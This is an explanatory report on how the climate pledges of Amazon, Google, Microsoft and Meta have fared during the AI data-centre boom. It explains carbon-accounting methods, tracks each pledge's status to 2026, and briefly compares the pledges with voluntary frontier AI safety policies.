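# AI companies' weakened climate pledges and what they show about voluntary safety commitments

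## What did the companies promise, and what do the promises mean?

Between 2019 and 2021, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook (renamed Meta in late 2021) publicly promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Most of the targets are due in 2030. The companies then built data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) so fast that their emissions rose steeply. By November 2026, Meta was re-evaluating its target dates, while the other three said they stood by theirs.

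Since 2023, the developers of the most capable AI models have published limits on what they would train or release before they had adequate safeguards. The climate pledges are older, and the companies report on them every year in tonnes of emissions, so people who want to know how far to trust a company's promise to restrain itself have started to look at that record. Readers need to know some terms to understand it, because a company can correctly report in the same year that renewable energy matched all its electricity use and that its electricity caused millions of tonnes of emissions.

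### How companies count emissions

Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 comes from fuel the company burns itself, such as the diesel in a data centre's backup generators. Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 comes from the rest of its value chain, including the concrete in the data centre, the factories that make the servers, staff flights and the power customers use to run its products. Scope 3 is usually the largest. Microsoft (2020) expected to emit 16 million tonnes that year, of which about 100,000 were scope 1, 4 million scope 2 and 12 million scope 3.

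Companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two accepted ways. The GHG Protocol, a partnership of businesses, governments and non-profit groups, writes the most widely used rules for carbon accounting. Since 2015, its *Scope 2 Guidance* has required most companies to report both figures. Location-based counting multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emissions of the grids it draws on. Market-based counting uses the emissions from the power the company has contracted for. Suppose a data centre uses 100,000 megawatt-hours in a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its location-based figure is 40,000 tonnes. If the owner holds wind contracts for the whole amount, its market-based figure is zero, even though the data centre draws the same electricity from the same grid.

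Each company chooses which of the two figures to use for its goals, and the choice can change the total substantially. Microsoft had expected to emit 16 million tonnes in the 2020 fiscal year, but its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) gives 12.88 million for that year by market-based counting. Although Microsoft's 2020 post does not state a method, counting those 4 million tonnes of scope 2 emissions by electricity contracts instead of by the local grid would explain most of the gap. The rules may change after a public consultation on the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance* (2015), which ran from October 2025 to January 2026.

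A company that wants to claim clean power can sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for the output of a particular wind or solar farm, or buy renewable energy certificates. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Renewable Energy Certificates (RECs)* defines a certificate as the rights to the environmental attributes of one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. A wind farm in Texas can sell a megawatt-hour to the local utility and the certificate to a software company. Only the software company may then report that megawatt-hour as wind power. If the wind farm was running anyway, the sale lowers the buyer's market-based emissions but may add no clean power to any grid. A certificate differs from a carbon offset, which represents a tonne of emissions avoided or reduced elsewhere.

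The meaning of a clean-power pledge also depends on whether the company matches its electricity use by the year or by the hour. Under annual matching, a company buys as much renewable electricity in a year as it uses in that year, regardless of where or when the power is generated. Hourly matching requires carbon-free power generated in the same hour and on the same grid. Suppose a data centre draws 10 megawatts around the clock, or 240 megawatt-hours a day, and a solar farm produces the same daily total, all of it in twelve hours of daylight. The annual match is 100%, but the hourly match is only 50%, because half the solar output exceeds what the data centre is using at the time, and the data centre runs all night on whatever the grid supplies.

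Google's figures show a gap between annual and hourly matching. The company has bought enough renewable energy to match its yearly electricity use since 2017. Yet its *Bringing COP26 to people everywhere* reports that, measured hourly, its data centres ran on 61% carbon-free energy in 2019 and 67% in 2020. Closing the gap costs money, and Malissard and Bertrand (2026) describe a trade-off between a cheap annual mechanism and a costly new market for hourly power. The EPA's *24/7 Hourly Matching of Electricity* lists practical obstacles too: many customers have no meter that records hourly use, and most American tracking systems do not issue certificates with the hourly detail that matching needs.

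Where a company buys renewable energy also matters. In its 2025 fiscal year, Microsoft matched 100% of its global electricity use with renewable energy but still reported scope 2 emissions of about 2.6 million tonnes, 13% of its total. One possible reason is that, under the GHG Protocol, a company can count a contract or certificate only if it comes from the market where the company uses the power, so a surplus in one country cannot make up for a shortfall in another.

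The remaining terms concern what a company does about the emissions it cannot cut. Traditionally, a firm that emits 10 million tonnes has called itself carbon neutral if it pays landowners not to fell trees that hold another 10 million, even though its own emissions still go into the air. Microsoft, which had claimed to be carbon neutral since 2012, conceded in 2020 that it had relied mainly on avoiding emissions elsewhere. Net zero is stricter. The firm must cut its emissions deeply, say to 4 million tonnes, and remove 4 million from the air. If it removes 5 million, it is carbon negative. Carbon removal can mean planting forests, storing carbon in soil, burning plant matter for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, or drawing the gas out of the air with machines. Microsoft's 2026 report says engineered projects usually take three to four years to start operating after the developer decides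 to go ahead, so a plant that is to count towards a 2030 target needs a decision by about 2026 or 2027.

### The pledges as first announced

Amazon made the first of these pledges on 19 September 2019, when it launched the Climate Pledge with Global Optimism, an organisation co-founded by the former UN climate chief Christiana Figueres. Signatories agree to reach net zero carbon across their businesses by 2040. Amazon's *Commits to net zero carbon by 2040 and 100% renewable energy* (2019) also sets targets of 80% renewable energy by 2024 and 100% by 2030, and restates an earlier programme, Shipment Zero, which aimed to make half of the company's shipments net zero by 2030. It sets no numerical target for Amazon's total emissions in any year before 2040. Signatories promise strategies "in line with the Paris Agreement", the 2015 climate treaty, but a company could double its emissions by 2030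 without missing any figure in the text.

Microsoft's pledge of 16 January 2020 was much more detailed. The company promised to be carbon negative across all three scopes by 2030, and to remove by 2050 all the carbon it had emitted, directly or through its electricity use, since its founding in 1975. It planned to bring scopes 1 and 2 close to zero by the middle of the decade, with power purchase agreements covering all its carbon-emitting electricity by 2025, and to cut scope 3 by more than half by 2030. Microsoft gave 2020 as the baseline for that cut in a later sustainability report. The company already charged its divisions $15 for each tonne of scope 1 and 2 emissions and of staff travel, and it extended the fee, at a lower starting price, to the rest of scope 3. It also set up a $1 billion fund for climate technology.

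On 14 July 2021 Microsoft added an electricity goal called 100/100/0. According to its *Made to measure* (2021), by 2030 it would buy enough zero-carbon energy to match 100% of its electricity consumption, 100% of the time, counted by the hour and on the grids it already used.

Google and Facebook both made their promises on Monday 14 September 2020. *Realizing a carbon-free future* (2020) set out Google's pledge to run all its data centres and campuses on carbon-free energy at every hour by 2030. It also explained that the company's annual matching fell short of this because, in some places and at some times, some of its electricity still came from coal and gas. Facebook promised net zero for its own operations from 2020 onwards and for its whole value chain in 2030. Two days later, the executive Mike Schroepfer wrote in *Facebook's path to net zero* (2020) that the value chain includes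 construction materials and the manufacture of servers. The value chain was the hard part of the promise because a company buys both when it builds data centres.

Google's net-zero goal came later. As first worded, in the days before the COP26 climate conference of November 2021, the goal was to cut "the majority" of Google's emissions before 2030, compared with 2019, and to neutralise the rest with carbon removal. A year later Google specified a 50% cut in its combined scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions. The cut is in absolute terms, so the target does not loosen as the business grows. Google's *Net-zero carbon* specifies that the target uses the market-based figure for scope 2.

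| Pledge | Due | Baseline | Covers | What may make up the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: net zero | 2040 | None given | The whole business; no scopes named | Offsets |
| Microsoft: carbon negative | 2030 | 2020, for scope 3 | Scopes 1, 2 and 3 | Removal, exceeding what is left |
| Google: 24/7 carbon-free energy | 2030 | Not needed | Electricity for data centres and campuses | Nothing |
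| Facebook: net zero | 2020 for operations, 2030 for the value chain | None given for the value chain | Scopes 1, 2 and 3 | Removal |
| Microsoft: 100/100/0 | 2030 | Not needed | All electricity use | Nothing |
| Google: net zero | 2030 | 2019 | Scopes 1, 2 and 3 | Removal |

Most of these pledges mixed commitment with aspiration, often on the same page. Microsoft's language was the firmest. It wrote that it "will be" carbon negative and that it was "committing" to this for all three scopes, but it also called the plan a moonshot and admitted that it depended on technology nobody had yet invented. In its 100/100/0 pledge, Microsoft separated commitment from aspiration more carefully than any other company did. It called carbon-free power at all hours on all the world's grids a "vision", because it could not bring that about alone, and called matching its own consumption a "commitment". Microsoft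 (2021) described the matching as a commitment again in a statement to the United Nations.

Google's wording was the most ambiguous. It listed round-the-clock carbon-free energy under the heading "Our new commitments", but in the key sentence of its white paper it wrote that it was "committed to operating on carbon-free energy" and would "aim to get there by 2030". Read literally, that makes carbon-free energy a commitment and 2030 only an aim. Yet elsewhere in the white paper Google promised that by 2030 "we will solve this problem for our operations". In *Google's third decade of climate action*, its chief executive, Pichai (2020), wrote of both "a commitment" and "aiming", and a news report, TRT World's *Google to run entire business on carbon-free energy by 2030* (2020), quotes him calling the target a "stretch goal". For net zero, a year later, Google used only the softer words "goal",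 "aim" and "plan".

In *Net zero carbon*, Facebook said it had "committed" to net zero in 2030 and called this "a challenging goal". Amazon's release describes its pledge as a commitment throughout, but a version on the company's European site adds a final line that calls the Climate Pledge both "our commitment" and one of Amazon's "bold, long-term aspirations". Critics can therefore quote the announcements to accuse these companies of breaking their word, and the companies can usually quote them in their own defense. None of the announcements includes a penalty for missing a target or a procedure for changing one.

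### The other kind of pledge

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules for handling severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In such a policy, the developer names a capability threshold, such as making catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already do, and tests whether its models have reached it. If a model has, the developer must have stronger safeguards in place, such as tighter security against theft of the model or better defences against misuse. Anthropic's first version also included a pause commitment, since dropped, to stop training or deploying a model until the required safeguards were ready.

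When these companies wrote their first policies, no law required them to do so and no regulator checked whether they followed them. Each company chose the thresholds, ran the tests, judged the results and decided whether its safeguards were good enough, and it could also rewrite the policy. At Anthropic, the board had to approve any change after consulting a trust that the company had set up to represent its public mission, but nobody outside that structure had a veto.

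This is why people compare the two kinds of pledge. In each case a company volunteered a limit and published it so that outsiders could hold the company to it. Both kinds are also expensive to keep. Matching electricity use with clean power every hour costs more than buying certificates to cover the year's total, and a developer that pauses gives up months of sales while its rivals carry on. Some of the same companies have made both kinds, since Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all published frontier safety policies too. In both cases, the company that made the promise can revise it. Google needed nobody's permission to set its climate target, to change "the majority" to 50% a year later, or to choose its counting method.

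## Which climate pledges were missed, weakened or kept?

Most of the pledges are due in 2030 and Amazon's in 2040, so it is too early for any company to have missed its main target. The 2026 reports show which way each company is heading. In *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset*, an article for the sustainability news site Trellis, Clancy (2026) put the latest one-year rise in emissions at 16% for Amazon, 18% for Google, 25% for Microsoft and 45% for Meta.

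A pledge is best described as missed only after its target date has passed. Before then, it can be off track, if emissions are moving away from the target, or under review, if the company is considering a change. It can also be reworded, if the company now describes it in weaker terms or gives it less prominence. A pledge is kept if the company did what it promised by the date it gave. Some pledges fit two of these categories.

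### Google

Google is off track on both of its pledges for 2030. It pledged to reach net zero, which includes halving its emissions from 2019 levels, and to use carbon-free energy at every hour.

*How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises* (Cruz, 2026), written for the consultancy GreenSeal, compares all four companies and lists Google's 2025 emissions as 14.5 million tonnes, 81% above 2019. That figure uses what Google calls an "ambition-based" measure, which leaves out some supplier emissions. Under the GHG Protocol's rules, the total is 18.8 million tonnes, but the rise since 2019 is almost the same, at 82%.

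Google's 2030 target has become much harder to reach. The company has to halve its 2019 emissions by then, but in 2025 it emitted 81% more than in 2019. It now needs to cut emissions by 72%, from 14.5 million tonnes to about 4 million, which means cutting about 23% a year for five years. If it had started in 2019, a steady cut of 6% a year would have been enough. If emissions rise by another 18% in 2026, it will need to cut them by about 30% in each of the four remaining years.

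Google's total emissions rose by 18% in 2025, and almost all of the growth came from suppliers. Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), wrote in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that supply-chain emissions rose by 25%, while emissions from the company's own operations fell by 2% even though its electricity demand rose by 37%. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* attributes most of the increase to computing hardware, steel, concrete and other supplies for data centres.

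Together, the three percentages imply that suppliers accounted for about three-quarters of Google's emissions in 2024, and for roughly 11 million tonnes in 2025. Google's 2030 target allows about 4 million tonnes in total. Even if Google ran all its own buildings on clean power, it would still emit nearly three times that limit unless its suppliers cut their emissions too. Brandt wrote that many of these suppliers are in the Asia-Pacific region, on grids that are short of carbon-free energy.

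Google's progress on its hourly pledge has stalled. According to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), the carbon-free share of the electricity in Google's data centres slipped from 66% in 2024 to 65% in 2025. Google had reported 67% for 2020, the year it made the pledge. Google needed a lot of new clean power to hold the share roughly level, because its electricity use has grown by 250% since 2019. But its use of electricity not covered by clean power has also grown, to roughly three times the 2019 level. In Asia-Pacific, the carbon-free share was only 13%. Trellis reports that Google has not ruled out natural gas for new data centres in the short term.

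In mid-2025, Google also removed the net-zero target from the page of its sustainability website where it had been prominent. The newspaper Canada's National Observer first noticed the change. Computing's *Google relegates net-zero pledge as AI energy demands surge* reports that Google renamed the page from "Operating Sustainably" to "Operations" and left the pledge in an appendix to its environmental report. Computing dates the old version to June 2024, which looks like a mistake, since the appendix was in the 2025 report and Notebookcheck, a technology site, also describes the change as recent. The current page, Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, covers clean-energy contracts, water, waste and wildlife, but doesn't mention the net-zero target or the hourly one.

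Google also changed the language of its environmental reports over the same period. Cruz counted five uses of the phrase "net-zero goal" in the 2024 report and none in the next two, while uses of "moonshot" rose from about four to about fifteen and then about twenty. He calls these counts indicative. The 2026 report still includes the aim of net zero by 2030, so Google has played the pledge down without withdrawing it.

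Brandt says Google was clear "from the start" that its moonshots were "intentionally aspirational". That is partly right, because Google's 2020 announcements used the language of both aspiration and commitment.

Cruz also counts an earlier step as a retreat. In 2023 Google stopped claiming that its operations were carbon neutral, a claim it had made every year from 2007 to 2022. This case is harder to judge because Google had supported the claim partly with credits for emissions avoided elsewhere, while its net-zero goal calls for removing carbon from the air. A company has not lowered its standard if it stops buying weak credits in order to pay for removal, but it has if it stops buying them and emits more.

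### Microsoft

Microsoft, which has promised to be carbon negative by 2030, reported emissions of 20.3 million tonnes for its 2025 fiscal year, up from 16.2 million a year earlier and almost 58% above the 12.9 million of 2020. The fiscal year ended in June 2025, so the figure is six months older than those of the other three companies, and Microsoft has kept building since then. BTW Media, a trade site, cites a Bloomberg report that the company adds about one gigawatt of data-centre capacity every three months.

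To become carbon negative, Microsoft planned to cut its scope 3 emissions by more than half from the 2020 level and remove more carbon than it still emitted. Scope 3 emissions were more than 17 million tonnes in 2025, after subtracting about 2.6 million tonnes for purchased electricity and a small amount for scope 1. The whole company emitted less than 13 million tonnes in 2020. Even if all of that had been scope 3, half would be about 6.4 million tonnes, so scope 3 emissions have to fall by more than 60% in five years to meet that target.

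Microsoft is also far from ready to meet the removal half of its pledge. At its current emissions, it would have to remove more than 20 million tonnes in a single year. In 2025 it signed contracts with 29 removal projects, which it expects to supply more than 45 million tonnes over three decades, an average of about 1.5 million a year. It also has contracts from earlier years and is by far the largest corporate buyer of carbon removal. But engineered projects take years to build, so Microsoft has little time left to order removals that will count in 2030.

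For that reason, reports in April 2026 that Microsoft had stopped buying carbon removal credits attracted attention. According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, The New York Times reported a pause in future purchases, and company leaders answered that the programme was not ending. In July, according to Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, played down the reports and said there had been "no change" in the company's interest in long-term emissions reductions. Neither answer rules out a pause, because a company can keep a programme open and stay interested in reducing emissions while signing no new contracts.

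Microsoft did miss one goal with an earlier deadline, which was to bring its scope 1 and 2 emissions close to zero by the middle of the decade. Its scope 2 emissions rose from about 250,000 tonnes in the 2024 fiscal year to 2.6 million in 2025. Much of the increase occurred because Microsoft stopped buying a cheap kind of renewable energy certificate, so it could have kept its reported emissions near zero by continuing to buy them.

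Microsoft says its commitment to becoming carbon negative stands. Nakagawa and the company's president, Brad Smith, wrote in the foreword to the 2026 report that their new approach "does not mean we are lowering our ambition". This leaves open whether Microsoft expects to meet the target. When Axios asked Nakagawa about this for *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026), she declined to reaffirm directly that the company was on track, and spoke of the difficulties facing the whole industry. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft struggles to fulfill its 2030 sustainability promise amid carbon-heavy AI expansions* (2026) attributes to her the claim that the target is still feasible, but the article doesn't quote her saying so.

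Cruz also finds that Microsoft's 2024 and 2025 reports stated the rise since 2020 in their text, while the 2026 report gives only the rise since the previous year. This change came in the year when the rise since 2020 was by far the largest. Readers can still calculate it from a chart in the report, which gives the total for every year from 2020 to 2025, although Cruz says they need a separate data sheet.

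Microsoft's hourly pledge, 100/100/0, is in more doubt than its carbon-negative one. On 6 May 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reported that the company was weighing whether to delay or abandon the target, citing anonymous sources who knew of the discussions. A spokesperson told Reuters (2026) that Microsoft continued to look for opportunities to maintain its "matching goal", and pointed to new agreements for 1.2 gigawatts of carbon-free projects in Wisconsin. Microsoft has both an annual and an hourly matching goal, and BTW Media reads the reply as referring only to the annual one.

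Microsoft does not appear to have announced a decision since then. Its web page *Powering sustainable transformation* still lists the hourly target for 2030, but this is weak evidence of current policy because the page is probably several years old. It gives Microsoft's renewable contracts as 7.8 gigawatts, against up to 40 gigawatts today, and describes 2025 as in the future. The July 2026 report is better evidence. Its foreword and one-page progress summary both present the annual match as an achievement, and neither mentions the hourly one.

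In its *Open Letter To Microsoft* (2026), ClimateAction.Tech, a network of technology workers, asks the company to restate its 2030 commitments as absolute reductions with dated milestones, and to match its electricity use by the hour in each region. The letter had only 33 signatures early in its two-month campaign, and some of its figures are a year out of date. Still, it shows that a few of Microsoft's customers want more than the annual figure, because Microsoft's emissions count in their own emissions accounts.

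### Meta

Meta is the only one of the four to say publicly that it may move its dates. In its sustainability report of 19 November 2026, two executives, Rachel Peterson and Blair Swedeen, wrote that the company was re-evaluating its "timelines, sequencing and interim milestones", including the 2030 date for net zero and its near-term intensity targets. They did not say when Meta would decide.

Meta said it had expected steady growth and falling clean energy costs when it set its 2030 net zero target, but that "the reality has been far more complex", according to the news agency AFP, quoted in eNCA's *Meta says 'reevaluating' 2030 net zero target amid AI buildout* (2026).

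Meta's rising emissions help explain why it wants to reconsider its pledge. Its net emissions rose by 45% in 2025, to 11.9 million tonnes according to Clancy or 11.8 million according to AFP. The total was 21.7 million tonnes when calculated from the actual mix of power on the grids Meta uses. Cruz had put Meta's 2024 emissions at 60% above their 2020 level, so the 2025 increase brings them to roughly 2.3 times their level in 2020, the year of the pledge. Emissions from purchased goods and services rose by 36% in 2025, and those from capital goods, which include buildings and equipment, rose by 58%.

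Meta also set a modest supporting goal of keeping its scope 3 emissions, which include those of its suppliers, no higher in 2030 than in 2021. By 2025 they were more than 105% above the 2021 level. To meet the goal, Meta would have to cut them by just over half in five years, or about 13% a year. Its near-term goals also include a 42% cut in scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2030, and Clancy describes Meta as far behind on all of these goals.

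After its re-evaluation, Meta could keep its 2030 date and buy far more carbon removal, move the date back, or replace the limit on total emissions with a limit on emissions per unit of computing or revenue. The announcement already weakens the pledge in one sense, because suppliers and investors can no longer plan on 2030. But Meta has been more candid than Google, which kept its date and made it harder to find.

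### Amazon

Amazon emits the most of the four because its total includes a delivery business as well as data centres. Cruz gives its 2025 emissions as 80.9 million tonnes, 58% above 2019, the year it made its pledge. The company is still striving for net zero by 2040, according to Holder (2026) in *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power*, an article in the trade publication BusinessGreen.

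Amazon can stand by that pledge more easily than the others can stand by theirs. The pledge has no interim limit, so a 58% rise in emissions does not break it, and Amazon has fifteen years left. Outsiders therefore have to choose their own benchmark for its progress. A straight line from the 2019 level to zero in 2040 would have put Amazon's emissions almost 30% below their starting point by 2025. That benchmark is slightly too strict because the pledge allows offsets for whatever emissions remain in 2040, but no reasonable path to net zero begins with an increase of more than half.

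Amazon prefers to emphasize its emissions per dollar of sales, which fell by 38% between 2019 and 2025, by Cruz's calculation. Its total emissions still rose over that period because its sales grew to about two and a half times their 2019 level.

In 2026 Amazon added another target of the same type, a 2030 carbon-intensity target for its electricity use, according to Clancy. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of electricity, so total emissions can still rise. If Amazon halved its emissions per megawatt-hour but tripled its electricity use, it would emit 50% more from electricity and could still report a large improvement. Amazon keeps its 2040 pledge and now also has a target to meet in 2030, when the other companies face limits on their total emissions or on the sources of each hour's power.

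In 2023 Amazon also dropped Shipment Zero, its goal of making half of all shipments net zero by 2030. It argued that a separate goal for one part of the business no longer made sense alongside its 2040 pledge. That same year, the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate targets against climate science, removed Amazon from its list of committed companies because Amazon had not submitted targets for approval in time.

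### How the pledges stand

Google and Microsoft both argue that their record looks better when compared with what they would have emitted had they not acted. Google estimates that its 2025 emissions would have been five times larger without its clean-energy contracts and its more efficient hardware and software. Microsoft estimates that it would have emitted 34 million tonnes without four of its programmes, compared with the 20 million it reported. These estimates come from the companies' own models, though the contracts behind them are real. Both companies' pledges apply to their actual emissions, which have risen.

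The table covers the pledges that still stood in November 2026, along with Microsoft's goal for the middle of the decade.

| Pledge | Latest figure | Formal status | What changed | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: halve 2019 emissions by 2030 and neutralise the rest | 14.5 million tonnes, 81% above 2019 | Stands as an aim | Moved off the main sustainability page in 2025; now a "moonshot" | Off track and reworded |
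| Google: carbon-free energy at every hour by 2030 | 65% in 2025 | Stands as an aim | Now described as "intentionally aspirational" | Off track and reworded |
| Microsoft: carbon negative by 2030 | 20.3 million tonnes, 58% above 2020 | Stands | Reported pause in buying carbon removal | Off track |
| Microsoft: scopes 1 and 2 near zero by mid-decade | 2.6 million tonnes of scope 2 | Date has passed | Stopped buying some certificates | Missed |
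| Microsoft: hourly matching by 2030 | 100% by the year; no hourly figure in the report's summary | Still listed on an old web page | Reported talks on delaying or dropping it | Under review |
| Meta: net zero across the value chain in 2030 | 11.9 million tonnes, up 45% in a year | Date under re-evaluation | Public statement in November 2026 | Off track and under review |
| Meta: scope 3 no higher in 2030 than in 2021 | More than 105% above 2021 | Interim milestones under re-evaluation | Same statement | Off track and under review |
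| Amazon: net zero by 2040 | 80.9 million tonnes, 58% above 2019 | Stands | New intensity target for electricity in 2030 | Off track, with no interim limit |
| All four: annual matching | 100% in the latest year | Met | Microsoft reached it for the first time without spot-market certificates | Kept |

### Why the companies kept annual matching

All four companies now buy as much clean electricity each year as they use, and they have kept doing so while their demand grew faster than ever. Google did it in 2025 for the ninth year running, and Meta has done it since 2020. Amazon announced in July 2024 that it had matched all the electricity it used in 2023 with renewable energy, seven years ahead of its 2030 goal.

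Microsoft met its 2025 deadline for matching its annual electricity use with renewable energy. *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative* (Nakagawa and Walsh, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the renewable energy comes from long-term contracts, generally with new projects that needed Microsoft's money to go ahead. The rest is the renewable share of its utilities' ordinary supply. Microsoft did not count certificates bought on the spot market from wind and solar farms that were already running, so its annual match is stricter than the rules require. Since 2020 it has contracted 40 gigawatts of new renewable capacity in 26 countries, of which 19 gigawatts is already generating.

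The companies did keep a climate promise during the AI boom, and they spent billions of dollars on it. But they chose, or at least kept, the promise that gave them the most freedom.

A data centre in Taiwan that drew 100 megawatts around the clock would use 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. If its owner matched that use by the year and across the whole world, as Microsoft does, it could sign a contract with a solar farm in Texas, where there is plenty of sun and land. A farm of about 400 megawatts would be enough if it averaged a quarter of its maximum output over the year. The owner could choose the cheapest project anywhere, regardless of when it supplied power.

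To match by the hour, the same owner needs carbon-free power in Taiwan at three in the morning, which the Texan farm can't supply. S&P Global points out that Taiwan, Singapore and Japan have too little land for much wind or solar, which is why Google's hourly share is so low in the region. Even where there is land, the last hours cost the most to match. Cheap solar covers the middle of the day and wind covers many nights, but for a windless winter night the owner needs a nuclear or geothermal plant, or large-scale energy storage that it may use only a few times a year.

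Much of that equipment will also arrive late. Google has ordered 500 megawatts from small nuclear reactors due to start between 2030 and 2035, and 200 megawatts from a fusion plant that the developer hopes to open in the early 2030s. Its contract with a conventional nuclear plant in Iowa begins when the plant restarts, which the owner has scheduled for 2029. Google has also begun to buy certificates that record the hour the power was generated, but Brandt told Trellis the market is new and will take time to grow.

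Annual matching also serves companies' commercial interests. S&P Global argues that companies like Google need all the power they can get, and that relying on clean energy makes business sense regardless of climate concerns. Wind, solar and nuclear contracts also protect buyers from swings in gas prices. Such companies would have signed many of these contracts without a pledge, so keeping the promise is weaker evidence of self-restraint than it appears.

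Annual matching also doesn't stop a company from burning more fossil fuel. In the same year that it announced its 100% match, Microsoft was developing at least two data centres that will run on natural gas, in Texas and West Virginia. Asked about them by Axios, Nakagawa cited reliability and the need to bring power online quickly, and a spokesperson said the company was exploring ways to mitigate the emissions. Microsoft can build both data centres and still match 100% of its electricity if it buys enough renewable power elsewhere. It could not do this under its hourly pledge, because each hour of gas power would count as a shortfall on that grid.

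### The developers that made no pledge

OpenAI and Anthropic have made no comparable climate pledge, and Elon Musk's xAI does not appear to have made one either. The three companies therefore have no target to miss, and outsiders have no yearly emissions total to compare with a baseline.

Some of their emissions do appear in the accounts of companies with pledges. When OpenAI trains a model in one of Microsoft's data centres, for example, Microsoft reports the emissions from the electricity under scope 2 and those from making the servers under scope 3. If OpenAI moved the same work to a supplier without a climate target, Microsoft's emissions would fall and it would appear closer to meeting its pledge, even if the new data centre ran on gas.

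## How much do the results depend on how emissions are counted?

Google, Microsoft and Meta each choose how to count emissions when judging their own pledges. The choice can change a company's total by millions of tonnes, and sometimes changes how fast its emissions appear to grow. But all three emit more than they did when they made their pledges, by any of their published totals.

### Microsoft's certificates

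Microsoft stopped buying spot-market certificates in February 2025. Mainly as a result, its market-based scope 2 emissions rose by 945% that fiscal year, while its electricity use rose by only 24%. According to Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), long-term contracts and the renewable share of local grids covered 78% of its electricity in 2024, and certificates brought the reported match up to 100%.

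Microsoft blamed the rise in its total emissions on both data-centre growth and the end of the certificates. As ESG Today's *Microsoft's Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals* points out, Microsoft did not say in its report how much each contributed, but the fact sheet allows an estimate. Scope 2 emissions rose by 2.45 million tonnes, from 0.26 million to 2.71 million, slightly more than Microsoft's rounded percentages imply. That is 60% of the increase in total emissions, which rose by 4.1 million tonnes, from 16.2 million to 20.3 million. If scope 2 emissions had grown by 24%, in line with electricity use, they would have reached only 0.32 million tonnes, and total emissions would have been 17.9 million, 10% above 2024 instead of 25%.

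Removing the certificates from 2024 as well still gives an increase of about 10% from 2024 to 2025. The certificates covered about 22% of Microsoft's electricity in 2024, or 6.6 million megawatt-hours. At the average emissions of the grids Microsoft uses, generating that much power emits about 2.2 million tonnes, which raises the 2024 total to 18.4 million. The true increase may be smaller, because Microsoft probably used many of the certificates on grids with higher emissions than its average. Three-quarters of its scope 2 emissions in 2025 were in Asia.

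Much of the remaining growth is a real increase in emissions rather than a result of how they are counted. Microsoft's emissions from capital goods, which include servers, rose by 44% in a year, from 6.3 million to 9.0 million tonnes. Certificates for the company's own electricity would not have changed that.

Another of Microsoft's accounting choices lowered its reported 2025 total. Scope 3 includes emissions from the electricity that customers' Xbox consoles and Surface computers use. In 2025 Microsoft applied some of its renewable electricity to those devices, which it had not done in the previous two years, and so reported 0.83 million tonnes for them instead of 1.85 million. Without that deduction, its total would have risen by 31%.

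Microsoft also departs from the GHG Protocol in three categories of scope 3 when it measures progress towards its pledge. For example, the protocol counts a new console's lifetime electricity use in the year of sale, whereas Microsoft counts the electricity that all consoles in use consumed that year. Microsoft also subtracts certificates for cleaner aviation and shipping fuel. The table shows how the different choices affect the result.

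| Way of counting Microsoft's emissions | 2025 total, million tonnes | Rise in one year | Rise since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's count for its pledge | 20.3 | 25% | 58% |
| The same, if scope 2 had grown only with electricity use (estimate) | 17.9 | 10% | 39% |
| The same, with no renewable electricity deducted for customers' devices | 21.3 | 31% | 65% |
| GHG Protocol rules for scope 3 | 21.1 | 27% | 62% |
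| Microsoft's count, with location-based scope 2 | 29.6 | 14% | 77% |

Location-based counting ignores certificates, so it gives by far the highest total but a smaller one-year rise than Microsoft reported. Microsoft is off track for 2030 under every method, because each shows emissions much higher than in 2020.

The accounting firm Deloitte & Touche reviewed Microsoft's 2025 figures and found no need for material changes. It also warned that other acceptable methods might have produced "materially different amounts". Its review did not cover earlier years or Microsoft's progress against its goals. Deloitte could therefore confirm that Microsoft had followed its chosen criteria without judging whether those criteria suited the pledge.

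Nakagawa told Axios that dropping the certificates raises reported emissions in the near term but creates more environmental value in the long term, because the money helps to build new clean capacity. S&P Global (2026) accepts this argument and describes the move as doubling down on decarbonisation. The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%* calls part of the increase "honest accounting". That seems fair, since the low 2024 figure depended on certificates that may have added no clean power.

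But Microsoft also stopped reporting whether it was carbon neutral and what percentage of its electricity was renewable by its old measure, so outsiders can no longer track either from year to year. Its fact sheet says it "discontinued" certificate purchases, while its main report refers to "pausing" them. If Microsoft resumed buying certificates before 2030, its reported emissions could fall by more than 2 million tonnes without any new clean power.

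### Google's and Meta's totals

Google measures progress toward its net-zero target with an "ambition-based" footprint, which in 2025 was 4.3 million tonnes below its GHG Protocol total. According to ESG Dive, the smaller figure leaves out some food purchases, as well as goods and services that Google considers peripheral to its main business or hard for it to influence. Google also subtracts emissions covered by certificates it buys for some of its aviation fuel and part of its suppliers' electricity use. Brandt acknowledges that some of these deductions go beyond what the protocol currently recognises.

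Which emissions are counted makes almost no difference to the trend since 2019, but it affects what net zero would mean. Google could halve its ambition-based emissions, pay to remove the rest from the air and declare the target met, while the emissions it left out continued.

Both totals also use market-based counting for electricity. For 2025, Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, reported scope 2 emissions of 2.8 million tonnes by that method and 15.1 million by the location-based method. Using the location-based figure would raise Google's total under the GHG Protocol from 18.8 million tonnes to about 31 million.

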